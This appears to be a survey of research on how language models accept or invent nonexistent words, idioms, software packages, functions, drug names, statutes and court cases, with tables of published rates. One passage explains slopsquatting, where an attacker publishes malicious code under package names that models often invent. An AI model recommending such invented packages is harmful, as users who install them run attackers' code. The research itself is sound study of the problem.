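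A model can choose between two strings without classifying either as a word or a non-word. To test whether it can classify them, researchers have to ask about one string at a time and report both the hit rate (the share of real words accepted) and the false-acceptance rate. In *Establishing Vocabulary Tests as a Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Martínez, Conde and colleagues (2023) did this with two vocabulary tests written for people, asking seven models of the time whether each item was an existing word.

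| Model | English words accepted | English pseudowords accepted | Spanish words accepted | Spanish pseudowords accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 92.5% | 0% | 96.7% | 92.9% |
| Llama-13B | 87.5% | 5% | 96.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-70B | 100% | 15% | 100% | 85.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 5% | 96.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 17.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 100% | 15% | 100% | 53.6% |

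The models' hit rates were about as high in Spanish as in English, but hit rates alone are misleading. Mistral-7B accepted every Spanish word and every pseudoword, so its answers didn't show which words were real. Several models also supplied meanings for the pseudowords. Spanish made up only 0.13% of Llama's training text and 0.77% of GPT-3's, which was evidently enough for the models to learn what Spanish words look like but not which plausible ones don't exist. The models are old and the tests are small. With only 20 English and 28 Spanish pseudowords, a single item changes a rate by several points.

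The near-perfect hit rates also depend on which words are tested. *How many words does ChatGPT know?* (2023) tested ChatGPT on words from the dictionary of the Royal Spanish Academy, which includes many obscure ones. When asked whether it knew their meanings, ChatGPT answered no for about 20% of the words. Other questions, such as whether the item was a correct or valid word, raised the false rejections to between 50% and 60%.

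Errors in the reference list can distort both rates. The Spanish test originally had 30 pseudowords, but Martínez and colleagues found two of them, "vegada" and "capillo", in dictionaries. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) describes a similar problem for models trained on speech sounds. Many invented spellings sound exactly like real words, so the test counts correct answers as errors unless it checks pronunciation.

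Jung and Gonen (2026) ran a much larger test in *PhantomBench*. They recombined parts of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones, including single words such as "Clutterine" and "Convulorrhea", and kept only those with no match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. That filter would have excluded "teached". Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) treated the item as real in 16.2% of answers when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. The models could often tell that an item did not exist, but they used that knowledge less when the question assumed that it did.

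Across all the questions, false-acceptance rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Jung and Gonen found that models that abstained more often on the invented items also tended to abstain more often on real ones, so a low rate partly reflects caution as well as knowledge of what exists.

### Invented idioms

Pseudowords at least have an unfamiliar spelling, but a false idiom can consist entirely of common words in correct order, so neither spelling nor grammar can rule it out. For example, Persian has a saying that the moon won't stay behind the clouds, but no such saying about the sun, although that sentence is just as grammatical and makes as much sense. *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested six models released by the spring of 2025 on 200 invented idioms and proverbs, including the one about the sun.

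They made the false expressions in four ways. Some swap one important word, such as the sun for the moon. Others reverse the sense of a real proverb, so that, for example, a foolish friend becomes better than a wise enemy. The rest imitate the typical structure of Persian proverbs or use traditional figures and customs. GPT-4o proposed candidates for these, and native speakers checked and revised them. Each model judged every expression twice, once when asked whether it was real and once when asked whether it was fake.

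Two further tasks required the models to produce idioms. In one, they had to name a Persian idiom or proverb that matched each of 200 definitions. In the other, they had to find Persian equivalents for 200 English idioms. Native speakers sorted the answers into correct idioms, real idioms with the wrong meaning, and expressions that are not Persian idioms. The last group includes literal phrases and word-for-word translations, so its size overstates how often the models invented something that sounded like an idiom. For the definition task, the table shows results for definitions written by people.

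| Model | Correct idiom for a definition | Non-idiom for a definition | Non-idiom in translation | False idioms accepted, average of both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.5% | 20.5% | 25% | 14.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 15% | 31% | 61.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5% | 27% | 56% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22.5% | 39.5% | 76% | 83.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.5% | 42% | 62% | 33.25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% | 69.5% | 94% | 20.75% |

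The wording of the question had a strong effect that the averages don't show. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 3.5% of the false idioms under one question and 63% under the other, and all six models did better when asked whether the expression was real. A habit of answering "no" would produce this pattern without any knowledge of idioms. The paper's appendix swaps the labels of the two questions, and with those labels a habit of answering "yes" would produce the same pattern. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent, giving the same verdict on an expression under both questions 86% of the time.

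Models that were good at producing real idioms were not always good at rejecting false ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the best at naming a real idiom and produced the fewest non-idioms from definitions, yet it accepted most of the false idioms. Qwen3-235B rejected about four in five false idioms but could hardly name a real one. It may have rejected them only because most Persian idioms were unfamiliar to it. The models judged no real idioms, so the test cannot show whether Qwen3-235B would have rejected those too.

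Hosseini and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the answers. Even with web search, the two models agreed with the native speakers on only 58% to 79% of them. GPT-4.1 often classed an invented expression as a real idiom with the wrong meaning.

The two DeepSeek models often merged pieces of real Persian idioms into new expressions that sounded right. These mistakes show why skill with patterns does not stop a model from inventing idioms. Producing such expressions takes skill with the patterns of Persian idioms, but rejecting them requires information about what Persian speakers actually say. More skill with the patterns only makes the false idioms more convincing.

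## How often do models invent software packages and functions?

Software gives the cleanest measurements of how often models name things that do not exist, because researchers can check a package against a registry, whereas for an idiom they have to ask native speakers. Churilov measured spontaneous invention and found that recent models invent roughly one in every 20 to 28 packages they mention. Dasu and colleagues instead had the user mention nonexistent packages, and found that recent models accept most of them.

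### Packages that models name unprompted

Churilov's study repeats *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), in which 16 models wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. The rest were programming tasks, each written by a language model from the official description of a popular package. Of the packages the models recommended, 19.7% did not exist. Commercial models averaged 5.2%, and open models, which anyone can download, averaged 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

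In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The table shows the share of package mentions that named an invented package, and the share of answers that contained at least one such mention.

| Model | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | All mentions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
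| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

All five rates by mention, from 3.63% to 5.02%, fall between the rate for the best model of 2024 and that year's average for commercial models. This comparison slightly favors the newer models, because the older method of checking names gives 4.61% to 6.08% for the same answers, close to the 2024 commercial average. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so they may have been in the newer models' training data. On this evidence, commercial models invented packages about as often in early 2026 as they did two years earlier, although they had become much better at programming.

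Open models seem to have improved more. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, did about as well as the commercial ones. But it is very large, and small open models still do badly. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half. Python's standard library modules come with the language and so are not on PyPI. Wrongly counting them as inventions would have raised the average to 32.3%.

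Invention rates differ less between models in Rust. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, gave 2,794 Rust tasks to 14 models, ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-5, and found similar rates across model families and sizes. They checked only the names in the code itself, and a Rust program does not download a package until the programmer also lists it in a separate file. Some of the errors were therefore confusions about how to refer to code, such as treating part of Rust's standard library as an outside package.

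All five models in Churilov's study invented more packages for tasks based on package descriptions than for Stack Overflow questions. Within each group, the more recent prompts had higher rates of invented packages. This may be because models know less about newer packages, but Churilov did not test that explanation.

### The same inventions again and again

Different models invent the same names more often than they would if the names were random. Churilov found 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript, that all five tested models invented. These were less than 5% of the different invented names but accounted for 42% of the times a model mentioned one (2,699 of 6,363). Individual models also repeat their own inventions. When Spracklen and colleagues reran prompts that had led to an invention ten times each, 43% of the invented names came back in all ten runs.

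The largest overlap was between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which had 344 invented names in common out of 1,005. Churilov suggests two causes for such overlap. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, including tutorials that call a package by an informal name. They may also extend the same naming conventions too far. The data cannot show which cause was responsible.

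This repetition creates a security risk because an attacker can publish a malicious package under a name that models often invent. Anyone who installs it on a model's advice then runs the attacker's code. According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

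### Packages with two names

Some names that look invented are correct code. Python programmers install the image-processing package `scikit-image` from PyPI but load it with `import skimage`. Pillow, another image package, loads under the name `PIL`. The November 2026 version of Churilov's study uses a published table that matches about 1,157 such import names to their packages. The study does not count a name as invented if the model used it only to load a package and the table links it to a real one.

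This correction removed between 144 and 207 mentions per model, more than any other. It also removed 26 names from the list of those that all five models had supposedly invented. Some overcounting probably remains, because the table leaves out rarer packages and covers only Python. Four of the 16 JavaScript names on the current list belong to Ember, a toolkit for building websites. Programs load parts of Ember under names such as `@ember/service`, but those parts come inside Ember's main package and have no npm entries of their own.

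A model that tells the user to install `skimage`, however, has made a real mistake, which Churilov's rule does not excuse. Packages usually have the same name for installing and for loading, so the pattern predicts `skimage`, but the established name `scikit-image` should block it. The mistake resembles saying "youngness" for "youth", where blocking has also failed. A model has better evidence against this error than against `serde_ultra`, because installation instructions in its training text regularly contain `scikit-image` where `skimage` would otherwise fit.

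Blocking is weaker in a registry than in a language, because an established package name does not prevent someone else from publishing under the regular one. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) examined packages recommended by coding models that run on a user's own computer. The models recommended both `skimage` and `pil`, which were listed on PyPI but which a classifier flagged as suspicious lookalikes. A person who hears "youngness" will understand it as "youth", but an installer fetches whatever package has the name it is given.

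### Packages that the user names

Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open models 270 requests that no program could satisfy, which they had written themselves, along with 91 solvable requests. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, classified the answers and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. On the impossible requests, the models wrote baseless code 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. The remaining answers were sound but not refusals, such as those that corrected a misspelled package name.

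| Size of model | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent items | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The percentages are rates of baseless code, and the last column covers a subset of the plausible nonexistent items. The smallest models did about equally badly on both main kinds of request, so the difference appears only in larger models. Model size was clearly associated with better answers on theoretical impossibilities, but the association was weaker for plausible items and fell just short of statistical significance.

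Unrelated models differ in age and training as well as size, so comparing them shows the effect of size only roughly. The smaller models in this study also ran in a compressed form that may have made them worse. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, are a closer comparison because they share a training recipe. The larger model wrote baseless code for 26% of the theoretical impossibilities, and the smaller one did so for 30%. On plausible items, the rates were 80% for the larger model and 79% for the smaller.

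MiniMax-M3, a 428-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering, was the main exception. It accepted only 31% of the plausible nonexistent items. However, it spent its entire text allowance on reasoning and gave no answer in 28 of the 361 requests, and eight of those 28 were solvable. Long reasoning alone does not explain its low acceptance rate. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, another reasoning model, wrote baseless code for 68% of all impossible requests, compared with 37% for a Qwen model of the same size that does not reason at length.

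About two-thirds of the baseless answers contained no warning. Another 19% included a warning that the item might not exist or that the task might be impossible, but provided the code anyway. In those cases the models had some relevant knowledge but did not act on it, much like the models in *PhantomBench*.

Rates also varied with the wording of the request. Models wrote baseless code for 64% of impossible requests presented as examples for internal documentation, but for only 43% of those from someone who was learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so the groups contained different tasks, but the wordings ranked in the same order when Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the kind of task. Requests that mentioned a deadline or a boss's instructions had middling rates, so pressure does not seem to be the cause. Models may be more willing to question a package when the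 user sounds unsure than when the user presents it as part of routine work.

The models hardly ever refused the solvable requests, which suggests that false rejection is rare, but the result might differ for obscure packages, which can be as unfamiliar to a model as invented ones. The study also included no closed models, so it does not show how often Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's commercial models accept planted packages. Churilov's rates do not show this either, because they measure spontaneous invention.

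### Is the difference one of rules and lists?

Dasu and colleagues conclude that larger models get better at recognising things that are impossible, but not things that could exist and do not. In linguistic terms, a theoretical impossibility looks like a systematic gap, which the rules exclude, and an invented package looks like an accidental gap, which the rules allow. Larger models would then be learning more rules without learning much more about which items exist.

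The two groups of requests do not fit this division well. The theoretical group includes made-up algorithms, such as "Zeta-Gradient BFS", a supposed network search method. No theorem forbids an algorithm with that name, so it is an accidental gap. In other requests the user's requirements contradict each other, which a model can notice by reading closely. Models did best on well-known impossibilities, which textbooks state outright, whereas hardly any text would mention that `serde_ultra` does not exist. Larger models may simply remember more of those statements. A fairer test would compare package names that break a registry's rules, such as names with a space, with invented names that obey them.

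Plausible nonexistent items also differ a great deal among themselves. The table shows how often models wrote baseless code for each kind.

| Nonexistent item in the request | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript package (npm) | 94% | 87% |
| Rust package | 87% | 84% |
| C header (a file that gives access to a library) | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| Python module | 63% | 50% |
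| Java API | 33% | 15% |

All of these are accidental gaps, so the distinction between rules and lists cannot explain why JavaScript and Java are 61 points apart. Inventory size might explain part of the difference, since a model will be unfamiliar with most real npm packages. But models also accepted 76% of the invented headers for a single C library, which has only a short list of real ones. Each category contained only 6 to 20 requests, so some of the differences may come from the names chosen.

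The models Churilov tested invented JavaScript packages less often than Python ones, but the models Dasu tested accepted planted JavaScript packages more often than planted Python ones. The difference could be due to the studies using different models. Another possible explanation is that models stick to a few famous packages when asked to choose one for JavaScript, but accept almost any name a user gives them because npm is so large.

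Misspelled names of real packages are also accidental gaps, but models wrote baseless code for only 14% of them. A model can replace the misspelled name with a very similar real one, and Dasu and colleagues counted that as a correct answer. A model could therefore pass without detecting that the misspelled package did not exist.

The distinction between rules and lists therefore holds only in a weaker form. Models are better at recognizing an invented item when something they remember or something in the request conflicts with it, such as a famous theorem, a contradiction or a similar real name. They do worst when the only evidence against an item is its absence from the list.

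### Functions and parameters inside real packages

A model can choose a real package and still invent functions or parameters for it. Functions are named operations that a program can call, and parameters are the named inputs they accept. The functions and parameters available to outside programs make up the package's API, or application programming interface. Each released version has a definite set of them, so they also form a closed inventory.

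Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, measured how errors depend on how common a function is. They wrote 622 short Python tasks, each requiring a particular function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. They counted how often each function appeared in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. A call counted as valid only if the model used a suitable function with an acceptable set of parameters.

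| Model | More than 100 appearances | 11 to 100 | 10 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 87.8% | 52.7% | 12.4% |

All four models did well on common functions, but their results varied more on rare ones. A model could fail by inventing a function, calling the wrong real one, or using the right one incorrectly. For GPT-4o, calls to functions that do not exist made up 53% of failures on rare functions, or about a third of all its attempts at rare functions. The Stack v2 is only a stand-in for GPT-4o's training text, which OpenAI has not published. Rare functions could also be harder to use, but Jain and colleagues selected functions of varied complexity within each group to limit that problem.

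In one of their examples, CodeGemma-7B had to get the latest upgrade details for a "compose deployment" and called `get_latest_upgrade_details`. The real function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. Both names start with a verb, as is usual in the library, but the invented one is closer to the wording of the request. Someone who knew only the naming pattern would probably have guessed the invented name too.

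Functions that belong to a single project are the rarest. In *XREPOTEST*, Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to write tests for 3,642 functions from real projects in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby. No model had a pass rate above 27% in any language. The researchers identify errors about APIs as the main obstacle when models see little of the surrounding project, although a test can also fail for other reasons.

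Newer models have improved a great deal on larger and better-known libraries. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, which are Python libraries for machine learning and scientific computing. In one task, models had to name a function from its description. The study compared each answer with the functions in every version it tracked, to separate functions that exist in another version from those that have never existed. The table gives the share of answers that named a function found in none of those versions, and covers only functions that changed, appeared or disappeared between versions.

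| Model | PyTorch | NumPy | SciPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.3% | 8.1% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5 | 38.5% | 10.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.7% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.7% | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.1% | 8.1% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 52.9% | 19.7% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 33.8% | 7.4% | 17.0% |

GPT-5 invented more functions than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have far lower rates. Churilov's comparison shows no similar drop for packages. One likely reason for the difference is that the libraries tested for invented functions are small and heavily used. Cipollone and colleagues tracked 5,178 public items in PyTorch and 2,566 in NumPy, few enough for a large model to learn most of them.

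Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models mostly confuse real functions rather than invent new ones. That fits GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 but not all the older models. For PyTorch, GPT-5 named a real but wrong function in 8% of its answers and one that never existed in 38.5%. When it had to fill in a missing call in actual code, it chose a wrong real function 18.7% of the time and invented one 13.2% of the time. The surrounding code seems to make models more likely to name functions that exist.

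How often a model invents parameters depends on whether it has to list them all. When GPT-5.5 had to write out all the parameters of a SciPy function from memory, 16.2% of those it gave had never been in the function's definition. When it filled in a call in real code and already had the function's name, 2.4% were invented. A programmer rarely needs every parameter, so the model can use those it recalls best and leave out the rest. Some of the parameters counted as invented may also work, because certain functions accept parameters that their definitions do not list.

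Cipollone and colleagues also found that models did worse on the changing functions in more recent versions of the libraries, even when the models' training data extended past every version in the test. They attribute the decline to people having written less code for the newer versions by the time of training. They did not count appearances as Jain and colleagues did, but their explanation is consistent with those counts.

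Models scored higher when they could reason before answering, but this decline remained. Cipollone and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 PyTorch tasks, each of which stated the required version, but the model never used the tool.

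## How do models handle statutes, court cases and drug names that do not exist?

A drug's generic name usually reveals its class, so a model can give a plausible account of a drug it has never come across, including one that nobody has made. Section numbers, case names and software package names reveal far less. These differences affect which mistakes models make. A model may accept an item that never existed, make a false statement about a real item, or treat a repealed law or a withdrawn drug as current. Many published error rates combine these mistakes.

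### What the ending of a drug name gives away

WHO and the United States use largely the same stems in generic drug names. A name ending in *-tinib*, such as imatinib, belongs to a drug that blocks tyrosine kinases, enzymes that help control cell growth. The stem *-cillin* marks penicillin antibiotics. The American Medical Association lists 655 such name parts, with the meaning of each and an example drug.

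Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, used that list to make up convincing drug names. From ampicillin they made "dimicillin", which keeps the real ending, and "dimiglimto", which has an invented ending as well. They searched Google to check that no drug had any of the names with real endings. Someone who knows the stems can reasonably say that dimicillin, if it exists, is an antibiotic, but it is a mistake to assume that it exists.

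The study tested ten models with two kinds of question. A multiple-choice question asked what the drug was and offered the definition that matched the ending of its name, two unrelated definitions and "non-existent drug". An open question asked whether the drug was effective for a certain condition, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the reply treated the drug as real. On both tests, models accepted names with real endings more readily than names with invented ones. Larger models were more likely than small ones to pick the definition that matched the ending, so knowing more about drug names did not prevent the mistake.

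Mo and colleagues give detailed results for three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Their results for the open question, averaged over 653 drugs, are below.

| Model | Real drugs treated as real | Invented drugs with a real ending treated as real |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 55% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% | 36% |
| Meditron3 7B | 86% | 71% |

Meditron3 is a version of Qwen trained further for medicine. It accepted more real drugs as real than the original model did, but also about twice as many invented ones, so it was worse at telling them apart. When Mo and colleagues asked models to reason before answering, the models generally accepted fewer invented drugs, but they also rejected more real ones.

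Models often describe invented drugs with facts about real ones. Mo and colleagues checked 70 answers that treated an invented drug as real, and 79% of them contained information about a real drug. In many of these, the model had treated the invented name as another name for the real drug. In 31% of the answers, every claim could be traced to real drugs, so someone who checked only the medical claims might not notice that the drug did not exist.

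Models seldom mention that they are inferring from the name. In another test, Mo and colleagues asked models to explain their multiple-choice answers about 70 invented drugs. They chose drugs derived from real ones whose endings the models relied on. Qwen picked the matching definition 41 times and mentioned the ending in eight of those cases. Meditron3 picked it 42 times and mentioned the ending in two.

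### How much do models know about real drugs?

A model that relies on endings can also be right about a real drug without knowing anything specific about it. Mo and colleagues estimated how much of a model's apparent knowledge comes from the ending by comparing the probabilities it gave to the correct answer for different versions of a name:

share due to the ending = (p(dimicillin) − p(dimiglimto)) / (p(ampicillin) − p(dimiglimto))

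Suppose a model gives the correct definition a probability of 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.7 for dimicillin and 0.1 for dimiglimto. The ending then accounts for 0.6 of the 0.8 difference between ampicillin and dimiglimto, or 75%. Mo and colleagues averaged this share over ten invented variants of each drug. They did similar calculations for the beginning of the name and for the combination of both parts. A model can use the combination only if it knows the particular drug.

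OLMo 3 responded to 51–59% of the drugs in almost the same way as to made-up names, according to *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), an account by Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo. For another 12–18%, it relied mainly on the name's ending. Ai2 adds that the model depended more on the ending when a drug was rarer in its training text. That link was weak on the multiple-choice test, with a correlation of −0.21, and Mo and colleagues found no significant link on the open question.

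Reliance on endings also leads to false statements about real drugs. OLMo 3 described antazoline as working like naphazoline, and attributed trials of other cancer drugs ending in *-ciclib* to seliciclib. All of these drugs exist, so checking the names against a list would not reveal the errors. WHO's list also would not show that a drug is no longer sold, because a withdrawn drug keeps its generic name. Mo and colleagues did not score withdrawn drugs separately.

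### Names mixed from real parts

The MixedEntities task in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), creates non-members by swapping whole words between the names of real medicines, animals, plants or bacteria. Species names suit this method because they consist of a genus and a second word that unrelated species often share. The invented animal "Penapis lusitanica" therefore looks like a real species name.

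The researchers discarded any mixed name that appeared in their sources, a list of 250,000 medicines and a biological database with over 145,000 records. Biologists have named far more species than the database contains, so a few of the mixed names may belong to real ones. The researchers generated 2,000 names of each kind and asked 13 models about them, with requests such as "Can you describe the animal...?" A language model judged whether each answer treated the item as real, and it agreed with human judges on 95% of a sample.

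The table gives false-acceptance rates for nine of the models. The last column, from a separate test in *HalluLens*, shows how often each model declined to answer questions whose answers are in Wikipedia.

| Model | Medicines | Animals | Plants | Bacteria | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3% | 10.6% | 28.8% | 35.5% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.5% | 41.5% | 45.2% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
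| Llama 3.1 405B | 9.2% | 10.9% | 14.0% | 11.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.8% | 67.9% | 74.0% | 83.8% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.0% | 19.5% | 71.3% | 80.6% | 15.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 78.0% | 76.1% | 89.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 10.8% | 61.9% | 75.6% | 93.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 68.2% | 82.1% | 91.4% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.3% | 93.4% | 98.6% | 96.7% | 7.8% |

Much of the variation reflects how willing a model is to answer. Llama 3.3 70B is the same size as Llama 3.1 70B but declined far fewer answerable questions and accepted many more invented names. Gemma refused to discuss real medicines as well as invented ones, so its 0% for medicines doesn't show that it knows which ones exist. A generally cautious model can still accept invented names. Claude 3 Sonnet declined more than half of the answerable questions but accepted nearly all the invented bacteria.

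Technical names made from real parts seem especially convincing to models. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the mixed names, but only 19% of the businesses, events and products that language models had made up for another *HalluLens* task. The scoring was strict and counted any information about an invented item as acceptance. One Claude model, for example, described "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant from Mexico, then added that it couldn't say more with confidence. These models all date from 2024. In the microbiology test, by contrast, the best model accepted hardly any of the made-up species.

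### Invented details in clinical questions

A doctor is more likely to mention a drug while describing a patient than to ask whether it exists. Several studies therefore hide an invented item in a clinical case. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, describes research in which models often elaborated on false details in simulated cases that physicians had checked. Prompts designed to prevent this reduced it but did not eliminate it. Another review, *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, cites a figure of up to 82% for how often models respond in detail to fabricated clinical information.

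*Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models notice fabricated medications. Mo and colleagues report that models mistook the names of Pokémon video game characters for real drugs when they appeared in medication lists. Those names were not built from drug stems, so a medical setting can apparently make a name look like a drug even without a drug-like ending.

Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, break down such errors more fully for orthodontics. They put 100 questions to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, without web search. Of these, 20 asked directly about something that did not exist, and 25 were realistic questions that included an invented detail, such as a fictitious brand of brackets among real ones.

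By the broadest count, 90% of the 500 answers contained a hallucination. Most of the hallucinations were references that the researchers could not verify, some of which may exist outside the two databases they used. Of the 225 answers to questions with an invented item, 98 (44%) described an invented device as real, even though some of the invented items were not devices. Allaf and Ozcan judged that 65 of the 500 answers (13%) contained errors that could change a patient's treatment, such as describing a treatment protocol that does not exist.

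The five models ranged from 73% to 100% on the broad count but from 10% to 16% on errors that could affect treatment. No two models differed significantly on those errors, so a ranking based on the broad count would mostly reflect how the models handle references. Allaf and Ozcan themselves decided which errors were serious, and an automated rule identified most acceptances by flagging long answers that expressed no doubt.

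### Why models seldom invent section numbers

Section numbers usually run in order, so a number gives no clue to the content, and most numbers below the highest one exist. But a legislature may repeal a section and leave its number empty, or reserve a number for later use. Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, for example, once had an Article 32, which is now repealed. Different laws also use the same numbers. The European Union's GDPR has an Article 57, but the Saudi law ends before that number.

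*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) covers both of these laws and distinguishes the possible errors: citing a number outside the law's range, citing a real article that does not answer the question, and treating the repealed Article 32 as valid. A model can also reply that there is no such article or that it is unsure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered correctly 60% of the time and fabricated an answer 24% of the time, although it could always abstain.

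When a law's provisions are numbered continuously, a model can easily cite one that exists without knowing the law. The GDPR has 99 articles, so a model that picked a number from 1 to 99 at random would always cite a real article, but it would pick the right one only about 1% of the time. A model that doesn't know which provision applies is therefore likely to cite a real but wrong one.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 numbered citations by 15 models. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% referred to a real provision that did not support the claim, and only 1.6% referred to a provision that did not exist. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia. Amazon's Nova Lite had the highest rate of invented provisions, at 5.8% of its citations. A language model graded the citations,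 and a team of three legal experts agreed with it in 91% of the cases they checked.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, found that models differ widely in how often they invent citations. When 33 models answered from memory, the 13 proprietary ones and two DeepSeek models invented hardly any, while several small open models had rates of up to 23.8%. Of the 19,815 invented citations, 16,209 named a law that was not in the statute book, and the other 3,606 named a real law but gave a section it did not have. Two Nemotron models produced most of the invented laws, so these proportions may not be typical. Still, it makes sense that models invented more laws than sections, because a guessed title can easily match no law, while a guessed section number often matches a real section.

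These low rates show only that the sections exist, not that they are relevant. The Thai count also leaves out sections of repealed laws when the researchers did not have their text, so it does not reliably measure how often models cite outdated law.

### Court cases that look real

American lawyers cite court decisions in a standard form, such as *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, 678 F.Supp.3d 443 (S.D.N.Y. 2023). The parties' names come first, and the decision starts on page 443 of volume 678 in the third series of the Federal Supplement, which collects decisions of federal trial courts. The brackets contain the court, here the one for southern New York, and the year. Nearly any pair of parties and nearly any page number are plausible, so an invented citation can have the correct form but lead to the middle of an unrelated decision, or to nothing.

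*Mata* is the best-known case about invented citations. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Dahl and colleagues reported in 2024 that general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of legal questions. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites that result and a later one, in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions even though they search legal documents before answering. Both figures include false statements about real cases, so they do not show how often models invented a case.

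Newer models have not clearly improved on this. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent decline in the share of citations that successive GPT models hallucinated. *Commit or Abstain?* notes that GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. One reason may be that newer models cite more cases per document and choose less famous ones. Those are harder to recall, so a model could recall more cases than its predecessor and still have the same error rate.

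*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) gave models the harder task of supplying suitable American cases from memory. On the tests that depended most on recall, 20 of 21 models gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time. Larger models and those trained on legal text did only slightly better. But a misleading answer could name a real case that did not fit, so this rate is not the rate of invented cases either.

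Invented cases are easier to catch than false claims about real ones. The best automated checker in *Who Checks the Citations?* reliably detected nonexistent cases but struggled with misquotations and misrepresented content. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute in which a lawyer used AI to revise a brief. When the other side pointed out fabricated quotations, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

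### Counting fake citations in court

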